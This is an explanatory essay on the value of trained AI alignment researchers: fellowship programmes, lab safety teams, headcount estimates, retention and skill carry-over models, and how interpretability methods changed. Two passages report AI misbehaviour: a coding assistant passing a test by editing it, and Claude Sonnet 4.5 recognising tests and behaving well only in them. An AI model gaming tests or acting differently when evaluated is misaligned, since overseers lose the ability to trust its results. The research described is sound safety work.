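# Trained alignment researchers as a lasting asset, and their loss to capabilities work

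## What is a trained alignment researcher, and what counts as leaving?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. The field exists because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its answers score well, but the model can score well in ways its developers did not want. For example, a coding assistant may learn to pass a test by editing the test. An alignment researcher might spend a week building tasks that allow this shortcut, counting how often the model takes it, and testing whether a change in training makes it do so less often.

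Safety work includes alignment research, evaluation, security, policy and field-building, as long as the aim is to reduce severe harm from AI, regardless of the employer. An engineer who keeps thieves from copying a model's files does safety work, and so does a civil servant who drafts a rule on reporting AI accidents. Capabilities work mainly aims to make AI systems more capable. The standard example is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. An engineer who tests which mix of web pages and computer code produces a stronger model does capabilities work.

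Both kinds of work happen at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the same lab, one team may be preparing the next, larger model while another tests whether the current one deceives its users.

A trained alignment researcher is someone who has learned to do alignment research under supervision, usually in a fellowship or on a company's safety team, and can now run a project with little help. Training one takes time from the few experienced researchers and a lot of money for computing. Whether this investment has lasting value depends on how long the skill stays useful and how long the researcher keeps using it for safety.

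### How a fellowship works

A fellowship pays newcomers to do safety research under a mentor for several months. The nonprofit MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) runs one of the largest, which had 631 alumni when it opened applications for its winter 2027 cohort.

Applicants to MATS need no earlier experience in AI safety, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. They apply first to a broad track, such as empirical research, theory, policy or systems security, and then to streams within it, each with its own mentors and research agenda. Mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to produce a single offer. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-executive director, the host noted that applicants effectively need some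 tangible research output to get in. Many fellows therefore already have some research skill when they arrive.

The winter 2027 programme runs for 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley or London. Each fellow receives a stipend of $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in all, along with housing, travel and weekday meals. Technical fellows also get a compute budget, which pays for rented computing time to run experiments on AI models. It can be up to $16,000 a month, two and a half times the stipend.

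Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with research strategy, clears obstacles and coordinates the project. About halfway through, fellows submit a research plan, and at the end they present their results at a symposium.

After the 12-week fellowship, fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a slightly higher stipend and more computing. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply, and its call for the summer 2026 cohort put the share of all fellows who continue at roughly 75%. Nine to fifteen months of supervised research therefore describes most graduates' training better than 12 weeks does.

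MATS's terms differ between cohorts. The autumn 2026 programme, which MATS added when it moved to three cohorts a year, lasted 10 weeks and paid $5,000 a month. It also opened tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations. The alumni total and any statement about "fellowship graduates" therefore cover policy researchers, founders and others who do safety work but are not alignment researchers.

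Other programmes follow a similar plan. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, at a research centre in Berkeley, lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and gives empirical researchers about $15,000 a month for computing. It also helps fellows find a job afterwards. On the policy side, 74 people took part in GovAI's full-time three-month fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

What a fellow learns depends heavily on the mentor's agenda. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects offered by four programmes and likens each one to a bet. A mentor who takes on three fellows to study one technique is also betting that people who know it will still be useful some years later.

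### Safety teams inside the companies

The other main way researchers train is on the job. A new member of a frontier lab's safety team works beside experienced researchers, on models that outsiders often cannot examine, and with far more computing power than a fellowship provides.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about these teams for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. OpenAI named groups working on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), dangerous-capability evaluations, oversight and control, and automating alignment research, among others. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, a frontier red team that probes models for dangerous abilities, and safeguards. Meta named a combined team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security.

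Companies were asked on the survey form to separate immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, from forward-looking research, such as building a misaligned model to study it. Both kinds of work can train good researchers, but in different skills. Someone who has spent two years tuning filters for one product knows its weak points very well but may never have had to choose a research question.

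Companies have also begun to run their own programmes, which blurs the line between the two training grounds. Anthropic has a fellowship whose participants' work includes an open-source tool for auditing models. In autumn 2026 it took applications for a Residency aimed at professors, technical founders and senior engineers from other fields. Placements last six weeks to six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The Residency is advertised to people who want to move into making AI safe and beneficial, but its stated goal is for each resident to be able to continue in "AI research full-time", at Anthropic or elsewhere. A resident who went on to work on pretraining would meet that goal but would still be a loss to safety work.

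### How many people do this work?

No register of alignment researchers exists, so every figure for the field's size is an estimate. The usual method is to list organisations and estimate the relevant staff at each from its website, in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time researchers count as one. For September 2025, this gives about 600 people in technical safety work, at nearly 70 organisations, and about 500 more in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The method misses academics who do alignment research under another name, and its list includes few Chinese groups. It also covers the frontier labs poorly, placing only 85 of the 600 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

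Counting safety staff at the AI companies gives a much higher figure. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes a March column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. It reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The summary also warns that the column doesn't define "safety", so the total may include policy staff and content moderators as well as alignment researchers. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap between 85 and 373. The companies could settle the question, but when the Future of Life Institute asked for the number of technical staff on each safety team, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave one, "10+", for a team that works on product safety.

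Replacing the 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total to about 900, though this would include some non-technical staff. There is reason to think 600 is too low, because MATS alone had 446 graduates at the start of 2026. If three-quarters of them work in the field, as MATS reports, that is about 330 people from one programme, though not all are in technical roles.

Broader definitions give larger numbers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, writes in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI, including those working on policy. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd says he is confident, from knowing the groups involved, that thousands rather than tens of thousands of people work on misalignment. A fair working figure for technical safety work is 600 to 900 people, plus an unknown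 number of academics. In a field of that size, the departure of thirty experienced researchers is noticeable.

### People as an asset

An asset costs money once and yields a return for years afterwards. Treating trained researchers as an asset means asking what happens to a group's yearly output if nobody adds to the group. The answer depends mostly on two quantities, retention and carry-over. Retention is the share of the group still in safety work at a stated later date. Its opposite, attrition, is the loss of trained people from safety work, whether to capabilities work or out of the field. Carry-over is the share of a researcher's skill that is still useful after AI systems or research methods have changed. Any gains from the remaining researchers' experience help offset these losses.

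Suppose that 100 researchers finish their training, that each produces one unit of useful research a year, and that ten leave safety work in the following year. If the other 90 become 20% more productive, the group produces 108 units, and its value compounds. If they become about 11% more productive, the group holds its value. If a new kind of AI system makes a third of their skill useless and they learn nothing to replace it, output falls to 60 units, mostly because of obsolescence rather than departures. In that case the asset wears out, and it would lose value even if nobody left.

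The case for expecting a lasting return assumes that some of the skill is general. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* considers the objection that current alignment research would be useless if dangerous AI systems look quite unlike present ones, as they may. It replies in part that the world will be better placed if it already has "a thriving research community", even if many of that community's approaches become obsolete. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it assumes that the community's members will still be working on alignment when such systems arrive.

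The most likely candidate for a general skill is research taste, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Anthropic says it recruits senior people with no background in machine learning because, as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and "judge what is worth doing" increasingly matters most. Trained researchers differ in how much research taste they have. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd's programme distinguishes "connectors", who define new research agendas and often found organisations, from "iterators", who develop an existing agenda through experiments, and "amplifiers", who help research teams grow. A group of mostly iterators could have a different future from a group with many connectors, even if both had the same retention.

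### Four destinations

After training, people go to one of four places. Whether they count as having left alignment research depends on the work they do, not on their employer.

| Destination | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Work aimed at reducing severe harm from AI, with any employer | Testing new models for a government institute |
| Capabilities work | Work whose main aim is to make AI systems more able | Running pretraining at a frontier lab |
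| Mixed work | Work that makes AI systems safer and also more capable or easier to sell | Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers |
| Work outside AI | Everything else | Teaching, finance, a return to physics |

Work that serves both safety and product development is the hardest to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a chatbot's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This makes the model less willing to help with a crime and also more appealing to paying customers. The Future of Life Institute lists the method as product safety in its survey form, but it could as easily be listed as product development.

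A more ambitious example is what Kidd, in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he credits to the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. Whether it belongs with safety depends on that difference, which nobody can check until people have used it for both. Counting such jobs as safety work would overstate retention, and counting them as capabilities work would overstate losses, so they need their own category.

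The boundary with work outside AI is easier to draw, though 80,000 Hours counts earning money to donate as one way to reduce risks from AI. A former researcher who does this by working at a bank may do much good, but she no longer uses her research training, so here she counts as working outside AI.

A hypothetical career shows why the categories matter. Hanna, a physicist, completes a fellowship and joins the interpretability team at a frontier lab. After two years she resigns and joins a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. She has left her employer but still works in safety. Another frontier lab then hires her to run its safety tests, and a year later she transfers to its pretraining team. She has now left safety work, although her employer is the same and her public profile may not have changed. Three years later she resigns and leaves AI to teach physics in a school.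 A count of resignations from AI companies would include her moves to the nonprofit and the school but miss her transfer to pretraining.

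## How can a group of researchers gain value over time?

The researchers who stay can make up for departures by becoming more productive. Some of that gain can come from practice, and more can come when experienced researchers train newcomers, found organisations that hire, and build networks that speed up other people's work.

### Practice

A new researcher may spend a month on an experiment that turns out to measure the wrong thing. With practice, she learns to run a small version first and loses two days to the same mistake. The evidence that alignment researchers improve in this way comes mostly from their own reports. When MATS asked its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 what the programme had done for them, 32 of 123 respondents named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor.

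Skill and connections can make the whole group more productive, but a résumé or a reference mainly affects who gets a job. If another good candidate would have taken the job, the group gains little. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey, so the results probably overstate the programme's benefits.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average than those with less. This may be because practice improved them, or because stronger people tend to get research posts earlier. People also improve outside fellowships. One alumnus told MATS in a 2024 survey that staying in an engineering job, with its harder technical problems, would plausibly have made them a better engineer. Nobody appears to have measured the same alignment researchers' output over several years, so how fast they improve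 is unknown.

### Fellows who become mentors

Mentoring spreads one person's experience to several others. In the winter of 2023–24, 20 mentors at MATS supervised 63 fellows, about three each, according to the programme's retrospective by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. If one fellow in three later becomes a mentor, each mentor trains about one future mentor per cohort, and those who serve for several cohorts more than replace themselves.

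Some fellows later become mentors. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd named Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, Paul Riechers of Simplex and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research as both mentors and alumni of MATS. Kidd was one of about five participants in the pilot. But there seems to be no published figure for the share of mentors who were once fellows. MATS has had more than 100 mentors, so three examples don't establish how common this is. The programme could calculate the share by comparing its lists of mentors and alumni.

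Fellows can also start mentoring elsewhere. SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with professionals, typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar. Its mentors spend two to ten hours a week on the programme, which a recent graduate can fit around a job. Others help with selection. MATS had some alumni and other contractors judge the research plans of fellows who applied for its 2024 extension.

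Experience seems to make people better mentors. In the 2024 survey, MATS found that the most valuable mentors had more experience and more time for their fellows, while the least valuable were generally newer to mentoring or very short of time. Of the 72 respondents, 72% rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their fellow participants. Newcomers therefore learn a good deal from each other, which takes no time from senior researchers.

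Kidd has described mentors as a scarce group with a high barrier to entry. In a comment under his 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for its winter 2026 programme. Plenty of people are willing to mentor, but there is a shortage of people whom the programme's selection committee rates highly. A former fellow adds to the supply of mentors only by meeting that standard.

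### Organisations and networks

A founder can create jobs for researchers whom existing teams have no room to employ. Several alumni credited MATS with helping them found their organisations. One wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". According to the response about Timaeus, a similar research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Companies founded by safety researchers could end up serving either safety or capabilities.

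Kidd's essay makes the general case for founders. He writes that applications from would-be mentors grow by 50% a year while the number of researchers in safety posts grows by only 25%, and he wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At 25% a year, it would become six times larger. Growing tenfold would require 33% a year, and growing a hundredfold would require 78%. Kidd concludes that the field needs people who multiply the work of others, and he acknowledges that he has an interest in this conclusion as a founder.

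Existing organisations can also hire many people. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. Their main constraint was management. He believed one person on the Anthropic team had 18 direct reports, and said hiring managers ask whether a recruit is good enough to justify the extra supervision. On this account, a researcher who learns to manage enables an organisation to hire several others, whether she founds it or joins it.

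One sceptical commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that multiplier effects are "difficult to get and easy to overestimate", because recruits drift from the right problem to an easier but useless one. Another said that the median MATS participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and that half could not really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd replied that fellows' mentor ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had consistently risen. Kidd and the second commenter may both be partly right, since a group can become better at running experiments while thinking less about which experiments matter. If so, the multiplier is larger for carrying out existing research agendas than for finding new ones.

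Networks add value by saving researchers time, since someone who knows whom to ask can learn in one conversation that an idea has already failed. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme, 54% had met a mentor or adviser, and 15% had made none of the listed kinds of connection. One alumnus had kept up productive research discussions with a mentor for almost two years.

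In the same survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These gains come from the whole programme, including its money and office space, so the network accounts for only part of them. Departures can damage a network out of proportion to the number of people who leave. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs of collaborators, and if 25 people leave and lose touch, 44% of those pairs disappear.

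### The QARY model

The most complete formal attempt to value such a group is a set of models built in 2023 for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies them to student programmes and measures the benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work (2,000 hours) done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep a model working on inputs designed to fool it.

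For each participant, the model adds up expected research over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt

| Symbol | Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| s | Scientist-equivalence | Value of an hour of this person's work relative to a research scientist's, allowing for the chance of reaching each role. A professor counts as 10, an engineer or PhD student as 0.1 |
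| a | Ability | Research ability relative to the average in the machine-learning research community |
| h(t) | Research labour | Amount of research done at time t, where full-time work is 1 |
| r(t) | Relevance | Value of an hour on the person's topic relative to an hour on adversarial robustness |
| p(t) | Productivity | Output relative to the person's own career peak |
| d(t) | Time discount | Value of research at time t relative to research today |
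| q(t) | Staying in AI | Probability that the person still works in the AI profession |

A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs expected with it minus the number expected without it.

The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so s is 0.02. They do research for 58 years, from year 2 to year 60, and every other factor is 1. Each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the ten together yield 11.6. Without the programme they would have worked on topics with no relevance to safety, so r and the total would both have been 0. The benefit is therefore 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

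The example assumes that research in year 50 is worth as much as research today. CAIS's full estimates reduce the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, and allow for changing productivity and for people who leave AI. Together, these three adjustments lower the estimates by a factor of roughly 20 to 70.

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million before the three adjustments | After | Approximate cut |
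|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | 340 | 4.7 | 70 times |
| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 | 50 times |
| Student group at a top university | 2,800 | 140 | 20 times |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 | 50 times |

The discount could account for much of this. On its own, it reduces the 58 years of research in the simple example to the equivalent of 2.9, and the programme's benefit from 11.6 QARYs to about 0.6. The student group loses least because some of its members are already PhD students and will do their research soon. A fellowship whose participants start research immediately should therefore lose less than a course for teenagers.

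CAIS justifies the discount by arguing that work has more influence early, when a field is small. A good paper can redirect a field of three people far more easily than a field of 300. CAIS considers even a 30% discount plausible. The opposing view is that the most useful safety research has to wait for more advanced models. The choice between these views strongly affects whether experience is a lasting asset. At a 20% discount, a researcher has to become 25% more productive every year to keep the value of each year's work constant, and few people can improve that fast for long. If research instead became 20% more valuable with each year of delay, one year of research eight years from now would be worth more than four years of research today.

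The model has no explicit term for a move into capabilities work. The last factor, q, covers only departures from AI, so it excludes transfers from a safety team to pretraining. Such a move would have to be reflected in the relevance factor, r, which CAIS sets to 0 for topics of limited relevance to safety. The published description doesn't suggest that r can be negative, so the move appears to count only as a loss of future safety research and never as harm.

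Suppose a safety course leads a student who would have become a teacher into a career training more powerful AI systems. The model records 0 QARYs with or without the course, so it shows no effect. If one in five of the research careers in the simple example went into capabilities work instead, the programme would yield 9.3 QARYs rather than 11.6. If each year of capabilities work also cancelled out a year of safety research, the figure would be 7.0. That rate of harm is invented, and the real harm from such moves is disputed.

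The model also mostly leaves out how researchers help one another. It sums individual careers, and CAIS warns that it may miss diffuse effects and interactions between programmes. The weight of 10 for professors may partly reflect the students they train, but no factor covers a fellow who becomes a mentor or a founder who hires. CAIS calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses", so the estimates are more useful for showing which factors matter than for valuing any one programme.

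### A yearly rule

A simpler calculation follows a whole group from one year to the next:

Next year's effective stock = this year's stock × (1 − departures) × (carry-over + new learning) + newcomers × their starting value

The effective stock measures how much useful research the group can do, with one experienced researcher today counting as 1. Departures are the share of the stock that leaves safety work during the year. Carry-over is the share of skill that stays useful, and new learning is the skill the remaining researchers gain, as a fraction of what they had. The starting value is how much useful research a newcomer can do compared with an experienced researcher.

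The numbers in this example are invented. A group starts with 100 experienced researchers. Carry-over is 0.85 and new learning is 0.25, so each person who stays is worth 1.10 a year later. Another 24 newcomers, each worth 0.4, add 9.6. If 10% of the researchers leave, the stock becomes 100 × 0.90 × 1.10 + 9.6, or about 109. If 25% leave, it becomes 100 × 0.75 × 1.10 + 9.6, or about 92.

| Departures per year | People after one year | Effective stock after one year | Effective stock after five years |
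|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 114 | 109 | 142 |
| 25% | 99 | 92 | 72 |

If 25% left each year, headcount would barely change in the first year, from 100 people to 99, but the group would lose 8% of its capacity. With these inputs, capacity grows only if fewer than about 18% leave each year. Without newcomers, that threshold would be about 9%, so even the group that loses only 10% a year needs recruits to grow.

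Recruitment depends on the people who stay, because they mentor the newcomers. At three fellows per mentor, 24 newcomers need eight mentors. If each mentor spends a fifth of the year on them, the group gives up 1.6 researcher-years of its own work and gains newcomers worth 9.6. But a group that has lost many of its experienced members may not have eight good mentors to spare, and the table's fixed figure of 24 newcomers would then be too high.

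Researchers have measured only some of these inputs. The number of newcomers is the best known because fellowships publish their cohort sizes, but adding up the cohorts counts some people more than once. In the dataset behind *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 of the 647 alumni (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. Alumni surveys and public job histories give partial evidence on departures. Kidd cites a growth rate of about 25% a year, but this is the net change in the number of people, so it could describe either a field that keeps its researchers or one that quickly replaces those who leave.

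The starting value of a newcomer is a guess. CAIS weights a PhD student at 0.1, and at that value the 24 newcomers would add 2.4 instead of 9.6. The group that loses 10% of its members would then barely grow, to about 101.

No one has directly measured carry-over or new learning, but they can affect a group's value as much as departures do. If carry-over were 0.65 instead of 0.85, the group that loses 10% of its researchers would end the first year at about 91, slightly below the group that loses 25% but keeps more of its skill.

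## How much research experience carries over when AI systems change?

When developers replace one kind of AI model with another, some of what a researcher learned from studying the old kind goes out of date, and some still applies. No study has followed alignment researchers through such a change to measure how much of their skill stayed useful, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from earnings in other technical jobs, from what employers and fellowship alumni report, and from the history of interpretability, whose methods have changed several times since 2020.

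A researcher's skill has at least six parts. The evidence suggests that knowledge of particular models and tools becomes outdated fastest, followed by hands-on engineering.

| Part of the skill | Example | How well it seems to last |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of particular models and tools | Knowing which settings suit one version of a model | Badly, often only a year or two |
| Engineering | Writing the code for a large experiment | Writing code loses value quickly, but judging whether code is well designed does not |
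| Experimental design | Choosing a comparison that rules out a rival explanation | Well |
| Research taste | Dropping a project that cannot answer its question | Well, though it can be wrong for years |
| Understanding of how AI could fail | Suspecting that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test | Well, and it can gain value as models start to show the failure |
| Contacts | Knowing who has already tried an idea | Well, as long as the people stay in the field |

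How much carries over therefore depends on the researcher's mix of skills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tool knowledge makes up a quarter of a researcher's usefulness and loses half its value each year, while everything else loses 3%. Her carry-over after one year is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.97, or about 0.85. For a specialist whose usefulness is three-fifths tool knowledge, it is only about 0.69.

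### Other technical jobs

The best measurements of how skills become obsolete come from economics. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared 22.7 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. It counted a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements listed it in 2019 and it either did not exist in 2007 or had become 20 times more frequent since then.

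In 2019, 47% of computer and mathematical jobs required at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% of jobs in fields such as teaching and law. About 16% of the computer and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Across all occupations, specific software accounted for roughly a third of the change in required skills. For example, demand for Python grew while Adobe Flash disappeared. In computing and engineering, about 41% of advertisements asked for a new skill, both for entry-level jobs and for jobs requiring 12 years of experience.

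Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence:

Earnings in year t = w × [H + (t − 1) × a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is the career's pay per unit of skill, H is the skill a worker brings from university, a is the skill she gains each year, and Δ is the share of her job's tasks that are new each year. The factor 1 − Δ acts as the share of her skill that carries over from one year to the next. A worker who starts with a skill of 1 and learns 0.1 a year earns 1.63 times her starting pay after ten years if 2% of her tasks are new each year. If 8% are new, she learns just as much but earns only 0.87 times her starting pay.

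Deming and Noray tested the model on US survey data, collected between 2009 and 2017, on college graduates aged 23 to 50. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than graduates in other subjects early in their careers, but 33% more by age 50. The decline seems to come from the jobs rather than the degrees. Among people with other degrees who worked in STEM jobs, the premium fell from nearly 40% to 20% within a decade, while it grew for computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside STEM. *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), an earlier version of the research, described a steeper fall, of more than half in the first decade of work.

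Many of these graduates also change occupation. The share of computer science and engineering graduates who work in computing or engineering falls from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50, and moves into management account for nearly all of the difference. People with higher test scores leave STEM jobs sooner. Deming and Noray explain this by arguing that fast learners gain more in fields where knowledge accumulates. If alignment research works the same way, rapid change could drive out some of its quickest learners.

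The study supports the claim that technical knowledge loses value where tools change quickly, but it can't provide a carry-over figure for alignment research. Earnings measure what employers pay, which may differ a lot from the value of someone's research. The falling premium also doesn't mean that older engineers become less productive. Graduates in every subject earn much more as they age, and the premium falls because those in other subjects partly catch up. The survey also compares people of different ages rather than following the same people, and it ended before AI systems could write much code.

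Losing a tool need not hurt its users much. Deming and Noray cite research on what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Adobe Flash. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, and almost none of the programmers' skill with Flash itself carried over, but their wages didn't suffer because they quickly learned something else.

### What employers want and what alumni credit

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Most of the technical organisations were short of senior staff to supervise juniors, so they looked for people who could work with little guidance. They described research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. They also wanted people who could navigate a large codebase, judge how carefully code needs to be written, and coordinate with other teams.

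The interviews suggest that an experienced engineer's judgement of code is becoming more valuable as her speed at writing it becomes less so. Some teams at frontier labs said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to build entire features. Senior engineers get far more out of these agents than junior ones do, because they notice and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later.

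Some knowledge also becomes less useful when a researcher changes employer, even if AI systems stay the same. Many of the jobs that turn safety research into working products go to the labs' own engineers, who already know their company's systems. A researcher who leaves such a job keeps her general engineering ability, but her knowledge of that company's code is of little use elsewhere.

Contacts hold their value better. Employers told MATS that they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, more than on publications or interviews. A mentor who saw a fellow handle a difficult project can still vouch for her after the project's method is no longer used. Much of the useful knowledge in policy work is about how government institutions operate and whom to approach, and little of that changes when a new kind of AI model appears.

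Employers' forecasts also favour general skills. Most technical teams currently want people who can quickly run experiments within an existing agenda, but a majority expect people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. These impressions come from a small number of interviews with organisations that MATS chose. When a reader asked how accurate the forecasts in its 2024 edition had been, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

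In the 2025 survey by MATS, alumni most often named greater skill as a benefit of their training, followed by a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference. Thirteen named one-to-one support from staff. The share naming skill was 26% or 30%, depending on whether the total is all 123 responses MATS received or the 106 it analyzed.

In its written summary of the survey, MATS states that connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and that alumni named skill less often, but skill comes first in the survey's own table, with 32 mentions. The summary is right only if résumé, connections and references are counted together, which gives 75 mentions. How the answers are grouped matters for carry-over, because skill and connections can stay useful for years after a résumé or a reference has secured a job. The survey didn't cover which kinds of skill alumni had gained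 or whether they still used them.

### How interpretability changed its methods

The history of interpretability shows more directly what researchers kept and what they had to give up. Researchers have published at every stage of the field, and many of them have published at several stages.

Around 2019, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI were trying to explain InceptionV1, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Its layers are made up of simple units called neurons, each responding to some pattern in the layer before it. The researchers collected the images that activated a neuron most strongly and worked out what it detected. They then traced the connections between neurons and found, for example, how detectors for wheels and windows fed a detector for cars. They called such a connected group a circuit.

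Some neurons were hard to interpret, including one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and almost all of those in the last layer. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and four co-authors proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network that has more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and mixes unrelated concepts together. Their only example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he never saw another.

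**Transformers.** Researchers then turned to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer processes text in small pieces called tokens, and its attention layers pass information between them. Olah continued this work at Anthropic, which he co-founded. Neel Nanda, who co-authored the group's early paper on transformer circuits, later moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, according to Longterm Wiki.

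The researchers still aimed to explain networks by tracing their circuits, but most of what they knew about InceptionV1's detectors for things like wheels and windows did not apply to language models. They also needed new mathematics for attention and new software. Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a library that makes a model's internal activity easy to inspect, and hundreds of researchers have used it. Veterans had little advantage in learning a tool that was new to everyone, but they had more practice in deciding what to look for with it.

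**Sparse autoencoders.** Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret than those in image networks. In a small language model Anthropic studied for *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. If superposition was the cause, researchers had to separate the concepts mixed together in each neuron before they could study them. Many turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to separate them.

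The model's activity at one point is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original as x̂. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The second grows as more entries in f are active, and λ sets its weight. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will represent one concept. They still collected the examples that activated each feature most strongly, as they had with neurons in image networks, and still traced circuits. But the neuron was no longer their unit of study, and they had to become experts in training autoencoders.

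Much of that expertise lost value within about two years. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then deprioritized them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, explained that the team had mostly measured how accurately its autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity, without knowing how much accuracy would be enough. The autoencoders often did poorly in practical tests. For instance, the team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved largely false. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

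The team says its skills and "tastes" nevertheless transfer well to other safety problems. It lists working with a model's internals, investigating one behaviour in depth, testing competing hypotheses, finding the main cause of a particular action, and discovering unexpected patterns. Most of these are skills in experimental design rather than in using any one tool. This is a self-assessment, and the team has an interest in believing that its skills are still useful. The team also admits to serious tactical errors, so its taste in 2024 was partly wrong. It now limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks and tries simple methods first, which suggests that the failure improved its judgement.

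When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that was linked to this recognition. When the team subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The project depended on experience with model internals and on suspecting that a perfect score might be misleading, and neither is tied to one tool.

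Researchers at this stage moved between organisations but often stayed in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed the area's unsolved questions. When it came out in January, Bilal Chughtai was at the nonprofit-founded Apollo Research, while Nanda and Arthur Conmy were at Google DeepMind. By December, all three had co-authored the Google DeepMind post.

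The next tools describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In December 2025, Anthropic published work on training language models to answer questions about their own activity. Five months later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs no prepared questions. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately, so the description has to contain useful information.

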